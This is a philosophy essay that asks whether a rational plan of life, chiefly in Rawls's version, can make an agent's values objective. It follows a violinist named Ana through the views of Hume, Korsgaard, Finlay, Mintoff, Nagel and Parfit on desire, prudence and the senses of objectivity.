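# Can a rational plan make an agent's values objective? Desire, coherence and the problem of contingency

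## What would it mean for a plan to make values objective?

Philosophers who study well-being ask what makes a life good for the person who lives it. Some start from what the person wants, then correct for desires that come from ignorance, haste or confusion. In a leading version of this view, a person's good is whatever fits the plan of life they would choose if they were informed, consistent and far-sighted. Chris Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, traces the idea from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick to John Rawls, who in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) defined a person's good by "the most rational long-term plan of life" for that person. Critics reply that such a plan orders desires without showing that any of them is worth following, and that someone who started with different desires would have reached a different plan by equally good reasoning. Part of the difficulty is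 that philosophers use "value", "good" and especially "objective" for several different things, and a plan might provide some of them but not others.

### Ana's choice

Ana is a trained violinist who can try for a post in an orchestra, teach, or take an office job. She wants to play at the highest level, live near her parents and have a secure income. She also craves cigarettes, which she does not think worth having.

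A desire is a state that disposes a person to bring something about. Ana desires the orchestra post if she is disposed to take whatever steps she believes are likely to get it for her, even on days when she takes none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), this is the most widely held theory of desire. On one of its rivals, to desire a thing is for it to appear good to you, so Ana's craving for a cigarette would already be a kind of favourable evaluation of it. The disposition theory doesn't imply this. It leaves open whether Ana's wanting something counts in favour of her having it, which is a reason to start with this theory.

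A final desire is a desire for something for its own sake, and an instrumental desire is a desire for something because of what it leads to. Ana wants to play at the highest level for its own sake, but she wants new strings for what they make possible. Many desires are of both kinds. She may want to live near her parents, for example, because she loves their company and because they would help with her children. Her desire to win the orchestra post is harder to classify, because winning it would be one way of playing at the highest level rather than a means to it. Philosophers call this a realizer desire, and much of planning is working out what would count as realizing an aim that began vague.

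A preference is a ranking of one option above another, for whatever reason. Christine Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, thinks the word is misleading because it can be unclear which ranking someone means. Late in the evening, for example, Ana's craving for a cigarette may be stronger than her wish to protect her health. The cigarette then comes first if her options are ranked by the strength of her desires, but it may come last if they are ranked by what she ought to do.

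Ana's values are what she treats as worth wanting or doing, and these may differ from what she happens to want. Some philosophers deny that the two differ by saying that a person addicted to a drug does not "really" want it. Korsgaard objects that the addict obviously does want it in one familiar sense, and that anyone who denies this is using the word "really" to introduce an unstated view about what it is rational to want.

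A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. A desire, plan or value has normative authority if it settles what someone has reason to do, rather than merely moving them to do it. Ana's craving moves her, but it may have no authority over her. The same doubt applies to her love of music and to any plan she builds on it.

### What is good for Ana and what is right

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes well-being as what is non-instrumentally good for a person. This differs from moral goodness. A gift to charity may be morally good, but whether making it was good for the giver remains an open question. If Ana's father fell ill and nobody else could care for him, she might have a duty to stay at home even if that meant giving up the career that would have been best for her. A theory that identifies her good with a rational plan concerns how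 her life goes for her, so it does not settle whether she has that duty.

The boundary is less clear than this suggests, because people's plans include more than their own good. Barrett notes in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* that many of the things a person desires seem to lie outside that person's welfare, and he proposes that desires differ in whose sake we have them for. Ana might want to live near her parents for her own sake or for theirs. If she wants it purely for theirs, living near them belongs in her plan but may add nothing to her well-being. So what fits Ana's plan can differ from what is good for her, even on a view that ties the two closely together.

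### Three kinds of unity

A rational plan orders a person's aims over a whole life, meets principles of rational choice and would survive careful deliberation. Such a plan brings unity, which can mean three different things.

Unity at a time depends on whether Ana's present aims can all succeed together. Korsgaard says that a maximizer of satisfaction looks for the "maximum compossible set" of the objects of desire, the collection of desired things that can exist together and that yields the most satisfaction overall. If a good orchestra plays in her parents' city, the post and living near them are compossible. If the only good orchestra is a day's journey away, she has to give one of them up. She may have to give up a strong desire, since keeping it might mean giving up several others.

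Unity over time concerns the fit between Ana's present and later aims. At twenty-five she may care little about a pension, and at fifty a great deal. Her desires at each age might be consistent, yet those at twenty-five can still conflict with those at fifty, because when young she spends money she will need later.

There is also the unity of an agent, which Ana has when her aims belong to one person who acts on them as her own. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* discusses Korsgaard's example of Harriet Smith in Jane Austen's *Emma*, who lets Emma Woodhouse guide her instead of following principles of her own. Harriet's aims might be consistent and stay the same for decades without being hers in the relevant way. Likewise, Ana could have a flawless and lasting plan that her violin teacher drew up, yet lack this unity.

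Fit is also easy to achieve in one respect, because there is more than one way to do it. Ana could make her aims consistent by giving up either the violin or her parents' neighbourhood. If one choice is better, something other than consistency must make it so, perhaps the strength of her desires or the worth of music.

### Four senses of "objective"

In *Four Faces of Moral Realism*, Stephen Finlay (2007) surveys theories that treat morality as objective in some sense. He finds that they share only a vague commitment to some kind of independence from people's attitudes or practices. He adds that much of his discussion applies to normative claims in general, so his distinctions are useful for thinking about Ana's good as well as her duties. Four senses of objectivity need to be distinguished.

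A matter is objective in one sense if people can be wrong about it, because thinking something is so does not make it so. Even fashion meets this modest requirement. David Enoch, in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, points out that top hats are out of fashion only because of what people wear and think. Still, a man who believes they are in fashion is mistaken. Finlay's weakest kind of realism similarly requires that the truth of a claim not depend on anyone's attitudes towards that claim. It may still depend on attitudes towards other things, such as hats.

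In one sense, a value is objective if every rational agent would arrive at it by reasoning well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the opposite case for beliefs, where a judgment is subjective if it rests on evidence that is compelling for some rational beings but not others. If the considerations in favour of a musical life would persuade Ana but not an equally rational accountant, the value she places on it is not objective in this sense.

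"Objective" can also mean binding regardless of what one wants. A requirement of this kind would give Ana a reason to comply even if doing so served none of her desires. There is serious doubt that anything has such absolute authority. The error theorists J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce argue that moral judgments presuppose it and that nothing has it, so the judgments are mistaken. Finlay, in *The Error in the Error Theory*, disputes their account of what moral judgments presuppose but agrees that absolute authority does not exist. Other philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon and Russ Shafer-Landau, defend the view that it does.

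The sense of "objective" that sounds most demanding is independence from all attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the traditional formula, that to be a realist about something is to hold that it exists mind-independently. On Finlay's version, the facts in question must not consist in what anyone's attitudes are, or would be under any conditions. Enoch offers a test for this independence. A child who hates spinach says he is glad to hate it, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. This is funny because the only thing wrong with spinach, for him, is that he dislikes it. Someone who is glad not to have grown up in the eighteenth century, because she would then have accepted slavery, has not made the same mistake. Enoch concludes that people treat morality as independent of their responses. He adds that this shows what people mean to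 describe when they talk about morality, and leaves open whether such independent moral facts exist.

Values can be objective in one of these senses without being objective in another. If all rational agents would end up with the same desires, they could all share the same values, yet those values could still consist only in what such agents desire. This is roughly the position Finlay attributes to the philosopher Michael Smith. Conversely, smoking causes cancer whatever anyone thinks, but it takes a further argument to show that this fact gives a smoker who cares nothing for her health or her future a reason to stop.

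Wanting something for its own sake also does not show that it has value independently of the wanting. Korsgaard, in a passage that Langton (2007) quotes, distinguishes things people value for their own sakes from things that have value in themselves. Ana's playing could be a final good, serving no further end, and still have value only because she cares about it.

### What the plan supplies

A plan easily gives Ana objectivity in the sense that she can be wrong. Suppose she auditions believing that the orchestra rarely leaves town, when it tours for half the year. Given how much she wants to be near her parents, the post may not fit her plan, even if she is convinced that it does. She could also be wrong about herself, for instance if she expects to enjoy teaching but wouldn't. Korsgaard's example of this kind of failure is a person who mixes a martini with white vinegar, mistaking it for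 vodka. The error is in the person's factual judgment, not their will.

Korsgaard contrasts such mistakes with true practical irrationality, in which a person violates a principle by their own judgment. Ana would be an example if she lit a cigarette knowing that her plan excluded it and that she ought to follow the plan. The contrast matters because a plan has authority over Ana only if she can knowingly fail to follow it. If "you ought to see a dentist" meant only that you would be motivated to go once you understood what your happiness required, Korsgaard argues, it would be a hypothetical prediction, not a recommendation.

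So there are facts about what fits Ana's plan, and she can get them wrong, but they depend on her final desires. Enoch's second test is whether something would still have been true if people's attitudes had been different. If a plan takes its final aims from desire, the orchestra post would not have fitted Ana's plan had she never cared for music. The right answer would have been the office job, even though the orchestra, the salary and the logic were the same. The dispute is about three claims that the exercise does not support: that another rational agent should want what Ana wants, that the plan would still bind her if she stopped caring about its aims, and that playing the violin is worth anything apart from somebody's interest in it.

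### Hume on reason and final ends

The classic argument that reasoning cannot supply what is missing comes from David Hume's *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume was arguing against the old view that reason and passion compete and that reason should win. In notes on that section, Mattey traces this view to Plato's *Republic* and the Stoics.

According to Hume, reason can only trace relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and discover causes and effects. Neither moves anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and the arithmetic would not move him if he were indifferent to the result. Since reason alone cannot produce an impulse to act, Hume infers that it cannot oppose one either, because only a contrary impulse could do that. He concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave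 of the passions".

Hume also argues that a passion cannot be false, because it is an "original existence" and not a copy of anything. A belief, by contrast, represents the world and can misrepresent it. He allows that a passion can be called unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads a person to choose means that will not achieve the end. Even then, the fault lies in the judgment. Without either error, it is not contrary to reason even to prefer "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger.

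On this view, we can make all the corrections in the previous examples, about touring schedules and the pleasures of teaching, but we cannot criticize Ana for wanting to play or a rational person for not wanting to. Hume also explains why a plan can feel more authoritative than it is. Some passions are calm, and people mistake them for conclusions of reason because they cause so little disturbance. Ana's steady concern for a secure income may seem to her like good sense compared with her craving, but on Hume's account it is also a passion, only a calmer one.

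The argument depends heavily on the claim that passions do not represent anything. Philosophers who hold that a desire is an appearance of goodness reject this claim. Appearances can mislead, so on their view a final desire could itself be mistaken. They then have to say what this goodness is, which again raises the question of whether it is independent of our attitudes.

Hume's position is also a bigger problem for plans than the finger example suggests. He says that preferring one's own acknowledged lesser good to the greater is not contrary to reason either. If so, Ana can know that a cigarette is worse for her overall and smoke it without acting contrary to reason. Korsgaard argues from the opposite side that the principle of taking the means to one's ends does not specify which ends to have, and so cannot require anyone to put the greatest overall satisfaction ahead of a particular desire.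 Anyone who thinks Ana ought to keep to her plan when the craving is stronger therefore needs a principle that Hume did not recognise, even before asking whether music was worth wanting.

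## What does Rawls's rational plan of life offer?

Hume thought that Ana could knowingly prefer her own lesser good without acting against reason. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) sets out principles that would make some such preferences irrational, and he defines a person's good partly in terms of those principles. He needs this definition for his political theory, in which he considers what rules for society people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, position or aims. They need some basis for choosing between sets of rules. Rawls thinks they would want "primary goods" such as liberty, opportunity, income and self-respect, because these help with almost any plan of life. His account of the good has to support that list without appealing to justice, or the argument would be circular. This partly explains why he places so few requirements on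 a person's aims.

Rawls begins with simple cases. A good watch or a good spy has the properties it is rational to want in one, and someone who calls a man a good spy need not approve of spying. These judgments take the relevant purposes as given, whether a watch owner's or a government's. To assess a person's own purposes, Rawls turns to plans.

On Rawls's definition, Ana's plan of life is rational if it meets two conditions. It must be consistent with the principles of rational choice, applied to all the relevant features of her situation. Among the plans that meet this condition, it must also be the one she would choose with "deliberative rationality", that is, with full awareness of the relevant facts and after careful thought about the consequences. This plan determines her good, and her particular aims are rational if the plan provides for them. These aims need not be selfish. In *Rationality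 and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper points out that Rawls distinguishes egoistic interests *in* the self from interests *of* the self, which can also include religious convictions and concern for others. Rawls's definition covers both, so it is wider than the notion of welfare that Barrett tried to isolate.

Rawls expects a plan of life to be vaguer about later years. His principle of postponement favours keeping options open until the facts are clearer, so Ana doesn't have to decide at twenty-five where she will live at sixty.

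### The counting principles

The principle of effective means applies when Ana has a settled aim and the ways of achieving it are otherwise neutral. Suppose she wants to prepare for the orchestra's audition. If two teachers would prepare her equally well but one charges half as much, she should choose the cheaper one. If they charge the same, she should choose the better one.

Under the principle of inclusiveness, she should prefer one plan to another if it achieves all the other's aims and at least one more. Suppose two orchestras are equal in standard and pay, and only one is in her parents' city. Joining that one would give her everything the other could and also let her live near her parents. If she agreed with all this and still chose the other orchestra, Rawls would have grounds for calling her irrational, but Hume would not.

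The principle of greater likelihood applies when two plans serve roughly the same aims. Suppose two equally good orchestras in her parents' city are hiring, and Ana has a better chance at one because it has more vacancies. She should apply to that one, provided that doing so doesn't make her less likely to achieve any of her other aims.

Rawls calls these "counting principles" because a person applies them by more or less counting the aims that each plan would realize. They settle easy cases, but Ana's actual choice may be between a distant orchestra, where she could play at the highest level, and a teaching job near her parents. Neither option includes everything the other offers. Adding up the aims on each side would not help, because the totals depend on how finely she divides them. Living near her parents is one aim, or two if she lists their company and their help with her children separately.

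Inclusiveness also becomes harder to defend over a whole life, because a long-term plan affects what Ana will later want. If she never develops an interest in composing, why should it matter that she never satisfies it? Rawls answers that happiness depends partly on the proportion of our aims that we achieve, which a more inclusive plan tends to raise. If Ana would achieve three of her four aims, and she adds a fifth that she also achieves, the proportion rises from 75 to 80 per cent. But she would reach 100 per cent by making sure she never acquires the aim she fails to achieve, so the same reasoning can favour a narrower life. Rawls also answers that people have a higher-order desire for the more inclusive plan because it calls on more of their abilities. Much of his account depends on this claim about human psychology.

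### Choosing among the plans that remain

The counting principles usually leave Ana with several plans, each better than all those she has eliminated but none better than the others. Adapting an idea from Sidgwick, Rawls says that her rational plan is the one she would choose if she foresaw the consequences of each accurately, imagined them adequately, and made no errors in reasoning or about what she really wants. He calls this plan "objectively rational" and says that it fixes her real good. The best plan she can make with the information she has is only "subjectively rational". She could therefore deliberate faultlessly and still be wrong about her good, and this possibility of error is objectivity in the most modest of the four senses. Rawls thinks she should stop deliberating when more thought would no longer be worth the effort, even if she has not found the best plan.

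In deliberating, an agent can criticize some of her desires. A mathematician who wants to prove that π is algebraic cannot succeed, because it isn't, and would give up the aim on learning this. Other desires come from accidental associations, or from an overreaction to past deprivation. Ana may want a secure income so urgently because her family once lost its home, and she may want it less once she sees this. But Rawls doesn't condemn a desire for its origins. If Ana's wish for security fits her plan and helps it succeed, it is perfectly rational however she acquired it.

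After applying Rawls's principles, Ana may still want both the distant orchestra and a life near her parents. Rawls points out that advising her to maximize her expected satisfaction gives her no procedure for doing so. It is still "left to the agent himself to decide what it is that he most wants". Since the principles don't settle the choice, she has to judge directly how much she wants each thing and decide by the strength of her desires. Whether an informed choice has any special authority is a further question. Shope (1978), in *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires*, rejects such definitions of rational desire mainly because they rely on claims about what would be true under other conditions.

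### The Aristotelian Principle and the man who counts grass

Rawls calls his definition of a rational plan "purely formal", so it does not show what such a plan is likely to contain. He therefore adds a psychological generalization, the Aristotelian Principle. According to this principle, other things equal, people enjoy using the abilities they have developed, and enjoy it more as those abilities grow or become more complex. The pieces that delighted Ana when she was ten may bore her now, and someone who can play both chess and checkers will generally prefer chess.

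Rawls arranges activities in chains, where each activity uses all the skills of the one below it plus others. People tend to climb whatever chains they are on, but the principle does not predict which chains those will be. Ana might have climbed the chain that leads to difficult chess instead of the violin. People stop climbing when the burden of further training outweighs the benefit, or when it takes time from something they prefer. This is why few people develop elaborate ways to tie their shoes, although a prisoner with empty days might. Rawls adds that watching others exercise a skill makes people want to acquire it, which may be how Ana came to the violin.

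Rawls uses this principle to explain why friendship, meaningful work, knowledge and beautiful things have a place in most people's plans. He supports it with everyday observation, the play of children and animals, and the suggestion that natural selection favoured creatures that fit it. He says that an evolutionary explanation would not justify this part of human nature, which is a fact that planners have to take into account.

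The principle could be false of some people. Rawls imagines a man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls would first look for another explanation, perhaps that the man is neurotic and counts grass to avoid other people. But if he naturally enjoys nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him, a plan centred on counting grass determines his good.

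Rawls accepts this because his definition does not depend on the Aristotelian Principle. If he said that the man's life was bad for him because counting grass is trivial, he would be using a standard of worth beyond what the man would rationally choose, and would have abandoned the definition. His verdict is also somewhat plausible, since it is hard to see how a life full of music and company would be better for a man who cannot enjoy them. Still, many people would think that he is missing something, and Rawls can describe the loss only in terms of enjoyments or aims that the man might have had. If a treatment could awaken other interests, inclusiveness would presumably favour it because the man could go on counting and pursue other aims as well, whatever their worth. Ana's plan looks more sensible than his because of a generalization about what human beings enjoy.

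### Why no single aim can settle the choice

Rawls also suggests that people whose aims conflict describe those aims more exactly. Ana may discover that what she wants from the orchestra is to play demanding music with excellent colleagues, and that she could do this in a quartet near her parents. Teaching would then be the more inclusive plan after all. But this does not always work. A tourist who wants to see both the most famous church in Christendom and the most famous museum still has to choose between Rome and Paris.

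Choosing a plan would be much easier if people had a dominant end, a single aim that takes precedence over every other. Every choice would then be about means, and only ignorance or difficult calculations could stand in the way. Rawls considers several candidates for this role and rejects each one. Happiness won't do, because on his account it consists in successfully carrying out a plan that one has already worked out, with good reason to expect the success to last. Wealth and power are definite enough, but a person who never moderated their pursuit for anything else would seem inhuman. Ignatius Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, held that serving God was the only reason to prefer health to sickness or a long life to a short one. Rawls replies that when God's intentions are unclear, as they often are, believers face the same problems of balancing their aims as everyone else.

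People find pleasure in many activities, but it can serve as a measure only if it is a definite feeling, and Rawls thinks caring only about one kind of feeling is as unbalanced as caring only about money. Pleasures also differ in intensity and length, so a person would still have to decide whether a short, intense pleasure is better than a long, mild one, and how much pleasure would make up for a given pain. The utility functions of economics don't help either, because they only represent preferences that are already consistent. They assign a higher number to whichever option a person would choose, so Ana would have to know which job she preferred before anyone could assign the numbers.

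Rawls admits that a person who subordinates everything to one end does not violate the counting principles, though he thinks such a life "strikes us as irrational, or more likely as mad". The judgment of madness therefore has some other source. It is also in tension with his verdict on the grass-counter, whose life revolves around one activity too. The cases differ because the grass-counter has no other enjoyments to sacrifice, while the fanatic overrides aims he still has. But a fanatic who had lost his other desires would be much like the grass-counter, and if his plan was just, Rawls would presumably have to accept it.

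### Unity from the conception of right

If no single aim unifies a person, something else must. Rawls says that a person's unity shows in the coherence of their plan, and that it rests on a higher-order desire to follow the principles of rational choice within the limits of justice. He then makes the stronger claim that "the essential unity of the self is already provided by the conception of right." This conception consists of the principles people would agree to behind the veil of ignorance. These principles have priority over everyone's plans. If Ana planned to buy a violin by cheating her brother out of his inheritance, she would have to revise her plan, however much she wanted the violin.

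This priority also makes the looseness of the good less troubling. Nobody's rights depend on whether Ana joins the orchestra or teaches, so Rawls sees no need for a standard of correctness beyond deliberative rationality. If she chooses in that way, succeeds and finds the life worthwhile, nobody has grounds for saying that another choice would have been better. Rawls warns against simply assuming that each person has a uniquely rational good.

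The critic who says that a plan only orders desires can accept nearly all of this. Rawls offers no fact that would make one of Ana's just and well-considered plans the correct one. The unity he calls essential is the same for Ana, an accountant and the grass-counter, so it gives her no reason to play the violin. When he writes of freedom from "contingency and happenstance", he means the freedom of a person who gives justice first priority, and a plan could fail to give it that priority. He even allows that some people, given their aims and nature, may lack sufficient reason, from the standpoint of their own good, to care about justice. Society may still require them to comply, but it cannot truthfully tell them that they will be better off. These limits do not damage his political theory, which needs only a list of primary goods, but anyone who wants a plan to confer authority on Ana's love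 of music needs an argument that Rawls does not provide.

### What the plan takes for granted

Piper finds a gap even in the part of Rawls's theory that relies on principles. She imagines someone who wants to be a poet but gives up poetry because they give higher priority to a desire to act on the principle of maximizing utility. Another person ranks telling the truth above keeping her job, so she frankly criticizes her supervisor's clothes. Both follow their own priorities, but Piper thinks common sense favours the desire each sets aside. In her view, Rawls lacks a higher-order principle of rationality for settling such conflicts.

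Rawls admits that no principle settles every conflict between ordinary aims. Piper's examples are more troublesome for him because they involve desires to act on principles, and Rawls bases the unity of a person on a desire of that sort. If Ana's desire to choose rationally conflicts with her love of music, he needs to explain why the desire to choose rationally should prevail. He calls that desire "regulative", which describes its role in a rational person's life but does not explain why it should have that role.

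Drawing on Jean-Paul Sartre, Pawlett-Howell (2024) argues against Rawls in *Justice, Agency, and the Good* that a person's good cannot consist in their life plan, because planning extends what they already take to be good. Before Ana compares careers, an audition notice on a crowded board stands out to her and an advertisement for office work does not. Her commitments already shape what she notices, whether she deliberates at all, and what seems to be a reason when she does.

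A follower of Rawls could reply that reflection merely makes these commitments explicit so that Ana can pursue them better. Pawlett-Howell considers this reply and argues that reflection also alters them. Reflecting is itself a choice that a person makes for some purpose. It also encourages people to view themselves from outside, as if their states caused one another without their participation. A man may say, for example, that yesterday's humiliation produced this morning's mood, and overlook his own part in it.

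This argument is strongest against the idea that people make things good for themselves by actually planning. Rawls denies that they need to plan. He says that someone could achieve happiness by following spontaneous inclination, if by luck they lived as they would have chosen to live. His definition concerns a hypothetical choice, so distortions in actual planning don't refute it. But the hypothetical Ana also needs a starting point, and Rawls says that people choose between future desires in light of their existing ones. His reply may answer the claim that planning distorts a prior view of the good, but it doesn't answer the claim that planning extends one.

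### Goods that nobody planned for

The philosopher Charles Larmore rejects the assumption that people ought to live by a plan. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Autonomy of Morality*, he thinks Rawls's theory of the good misses the fact that many important goods take us by surprise. Ana's idea of a good life draws on what she has experienced so far, so it will leave out kinds of value she has yet to encounter, perhaps including the happiness of having children. Larmore also thinks such surprises are themselves part of what makes life worth living. A looser plan would not fully answer him because, as Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) notes in reconstructing his argument, a person can plan to find a partner without specifying whom, but cannot really plan for a surprise. Steinfath (2023), in *Plans, Open Future and the Prospects for a Good Life*, similarly criticizes the idea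 that people can rationally plan the future and shape it around their ends.

Mintoff (2009) defends a weaker claim about life plans, conceding that people can live well without one. An easy-going man may happen upon a job, a wife and a town that suit him, and a woman gifted at improvising may respond to events as a good jazz musician would. But most people cannot count on such luck or talent. If Ana wants to practise, visit her father and finish her accounts today, she would be foolish to ignore that these compete for her time. The same is true of her largest aims, where more is at stake.

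Mintoff argues that a plan can also leave room for surprises, because a sensible person will reconsider it when something important enough comes to light. He doubts that surprise is as valuable as Larmore believes. If Ana discovers at fifty that she would have loved science, her delight at the discovery matters less than the science does, and she might wish she had found out at twenty. She can learn about goods she cannot yet appreciate from people who have already lived in the ways open to her. Mintoff recommends starting from the patterns of life and the values that a stable society offers, and adjusting them to fit. He limits this advice to people who have real options and whose circumstances are stable enough for planning to be useful.

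Mintoff's treatment of love shows how a plan can control a desire without producing it. A girl eats sweets because she likes the taste, while her father watches and would stop her if they were bad for her. In Mintoff's terms, her eating is "subordinate" to her father's concern but not "motivated" by it. In the same way, Ana could love someone for his own sake and still be ready to end the relationship if it threatened to ruin her life. This answers the complaint that planners cannot love wholeheartedly. The plan also need not be what makes the person, or the music, appeal to her.

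The disagreement is sharpest over regret. Rawls holds that a rational person acts so that they need never blame themselves, however things turn out. Larmore, in a passage that Mintoff quotes, says that we may rightly reproach ourselves "for having been prudent at all". Suppose Ana turns down a touring ensemble for a secure post and realizes years later what she gave up. Mintoff replies that even moderately skilful deliberation usually leads to better decisions than passion does, and that she should not blame herself for a choice that was beyond her skill. He seems right about blame, but Ana may still have missed something of great value that she gave no weight when she made her plan. Rawls can say that her objectively rational plan would have included the ensemble, because a fully informed Ana would have known what touring was like. To answer Larmore this way, he must show that someone could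 have that knowledge and explain why the wishes of a person who had it should count as Ana's good.

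## Why should a plan outrank the desires of the moment?

Even a plan that Ana made with full knowledge would have to compete with whatever she wants at a given moment. Suppose her craving for a cigarette is stronger than any desire that opposes it. Most people would think her foolish to smoke, and many would say this is simply because she would end up with less of what she wants overall. In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard argues that this explanation is incomplete. Getting as much as possible of what one wants is itself an aim, and Ana needs a reason to put it ahead of the cigarette.

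### Maximum satisfaction as an end

Korsgaard's opponents think that practical reason contains only one principle, that we should take the means to our ends. They also think that a rational person maximizes the satisfaction of her desires. The two claims look compatible if the maximum is simply all of Ana's ends, realized as far as possible, rather than a further end. Korsgaard compares this with John Stuart Mill's argument for utilitarianism. Mill argued that each person's happiness is good because they desire it, and concluded that the sum of everyone's happiness is good too. But perhaps nobody desires the sum, and producing the largest sum may mean sacrificing the happiness of one person, who can fairly object to losing their share.

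Something similar happens within Ana's life. She already knows that she would be more satisfied overall without the cigarette, so telling her this does not help. She wants to know why a larger total of satisfaction is a reason to give up this particular thing. The principle of taking the means to one's ends does not answer her question, because her desire for a cigarette is also an end, and the principle only requires her to take the means to it, such as finding a lighter.

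Some reply that Ana doesn't "really" want the cigarette. Korsgaard objects to the word "really" and thinks the reply confuses deliberating with discovering desires that were there all along. Deliberation is supposed to settle what a person ought to want. She finds the idea that people have only the desires that suit their happiness "not only false but hilarious" as psychology. It would also make every smoker like the drinker who mistakes vinegar for vodka. Nobody could then knowingly violate the principle of maximizing satisfaction, so the principle would only describe how people behave. Korsgaard points out that if people reliably cried and stamped their feet when criticized, nobody would conclude that reason requires them to.

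Korsgaard thinks that addiction weakens the addict's control over what he does, and that he then tells himself that just this once it won't hurt, to hide the failure from himself. On her opponents' view, the belief comes first. Addiction clouds his judgment, so he believes that the drug is consistent with his happiness and takes it. Korsgaard's account seems truer to Ana's evening. But it requires something Hume would not accept, that the thought "it would be better overall not to" can move Ana even when her other desires are too weak to do so.

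It is also unclear what Ana would be maximizing. If it is the pleasant awareness of having got what she wants, the theory has strange results. Korsgaard retells a story Rawls used in his classes, in which the devil offers a choice to a man leaving for war. His family can thrive while he hears that they are miserable, or they can be miserable while he hears that they thrive. Either way, he will forget having chosen. A man who loves his family will choose the first, although the second would give him more pleasant awareness.

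If what counts is whether Ana actually gets what she wants, she has to weigh her desires, because counting them would give a whim as much importance as a career. She could weigh them by how good a reason she has to pursue each one, but then she is working out what she has most reason to do, which need not involve maximizing anything. If she weighs them by intensity instead, she relies on a particular theory of the good, which Korsgaard traces to the British empiricists. Korsgaard thinks it is consistent but dogmatic to insist that maximum satisfaction just is a person's good, because someone who insists on this has no answer for a person who asks why.

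Korsgaard does accept a weaker requirement, which she calls balancing. When Ana pursues one project, she should consider how it will affect her others. Korsgaard suggests that a person who never did this would be a mere heap of projects, each taking over in turn. Rawls's plan is closer to balancing than to maximizing, since he doubted that the advice to maximize was much use. Still, his principle of inclusiveness faces the same difficulty, because he supports it partly by appeal to a higher-order desire for the more inclusive plan. If Ana has that desire, it is just one among her desires, and tonight it may be weaker than the craving.

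### Reasons from the future

Perhaps Ana's reasons do not all depend on what she wants now. Sidgwick thought that rational people have equal concern for every part of their conscious lives, and he took this to be common sense. *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* disputes that it is common sense, because most people have strong preferences that conflict with it. Equal concern rules out, in an example from Parfit's *Rationality and Time* (1984), postponing a pain while knowing that this will make it much worse.

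Thomas Nagel defends prudence in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) by arguing that reasons are timeless. If Ana will have a reason at sixty to want healthy lungs, she has a reason to protect them now, whether or not she currently cares about being sixty. The present is only one of the times at which she exists. In Nagel's view, someone who saw no reason to provide for her own later needs would be dissociated from her future, as if only the present were fully real. The craving may still be stronger tonight, but that doesn't cancel the reason that comes from her later life.

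The philosopher David Sobel defends the related principle that anyone who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to help bring that about. He supports it by pointing out that the present and future person are the same. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, replies that this doesn't follow. Ana's birthday in ten years will be hers, but that is no reason to celebrate it today. Past desires also belong to the same person, yet a man who once had good reason to dig a ditch against floods has none after a hurricane has destroyed the house. And if Ana expects to lose her interest in music by fifty and care only about money, it is far from clear that she must start working towards that life now, when she sees nothing attractive in it.

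Shemmer adds that the principle doesn't specify how much weight future reasons should have. People discount them at very different rates, and we don't usually think that only one of those rates is rational. His objections are less damaging in the smoking case than in the money case, because Ana will almost certainly want to breathe easily at sixty, and at twenty-five she already hopes that she will be able to. Nagel's argument is most convincing when a person's present and future concerns agree in this way. When they don't, we need to know why the future ones should count.

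Worsnip, in *Eliminating Prudential Reasons*, goes further and denies that self-interest is a basic source of reasons. He imagines walking for twenty minutes through wind and rain to buy his daughter a hot chocolate. This leaves him slightly worse off, and morality doesn't require it, but it is reasonable because he cares about her happiness. It also wouldn't be a mistake if, on this occasion, he cared more about staying dry. Worsnip asks why he must give extra weight to his own happiness if he is free to decide how much extra weight to give hers. He concludes that our own well-being gives us reasons only if it matters morally or if we care about it.

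This need not leave a reckless person's future unprotected. Worsnip is attracted to the idea that a twenty-year-old who cares only about present pleasure has a moral duty not to shorten her life, because her older self will want to see her grandchildren grow up. The young woman cannot waive that interest on behalf of someone whose aims are so different. If her older self would also have preferred a short and intense life, she has no such duty. So if Ana cares about her health, that gives her a reason not to smoke. If she doesn't, her reason is like her reason not to damage somebody else's lungs. A defender of prudence will find this second reason too weak, or at least of the wrong kind, since Ana seems to wrong nobody by smoking. But the defender still has to explain why it is a mistake to care too little about oneself but not about a hot chocolate.

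### Parfit's present-aim theory

Derek Parfit's best-known objection to prudence is that it treats persons and times differently. According to the self-interest theory, Ana should do whatever is best for her over her whole life. As Rabinowicz (2016) explains, this theory gives special weight to her own preferences over other people's, but not to her present preferences over her later ones. Parfit thinks this combination is unstable. If Ana may ask why she should give something up for a stranger, she may also ask why she should give it up for herself at sixty, when she will have desires she doesn't have now.

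The present-aim theory is partial in both respects, because it bases what Ana has most reason to do on her aims at the time of acting. Parfit (1984) distinguishes three versions in *Reasons and Persons*. On the instrumental version, she should do what best fulfils the desires she actually has. If her craving is stronger than all her desires against smoking combined, she should smoke. On the deliberative version, she should do what she would want if she knew the relevant facts, were thinking clearly and were free from distorting influences. The result depends on whether nicotine withdrawal counts as a distorting influence. If it doesn't, and her craving survives an accurate description of lung disease, she should still smoke.

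On the critical version, some desires are also open to criticism even when they survive such deliberation, and reason may require us to have others. This version can also take account of a person's values and ideals, and ignore desires she wishes she did not have. Ana does not think cigarettes are worth having, so her present values are enough to justify disregarding the craving, without any appeal to her plan or her future.

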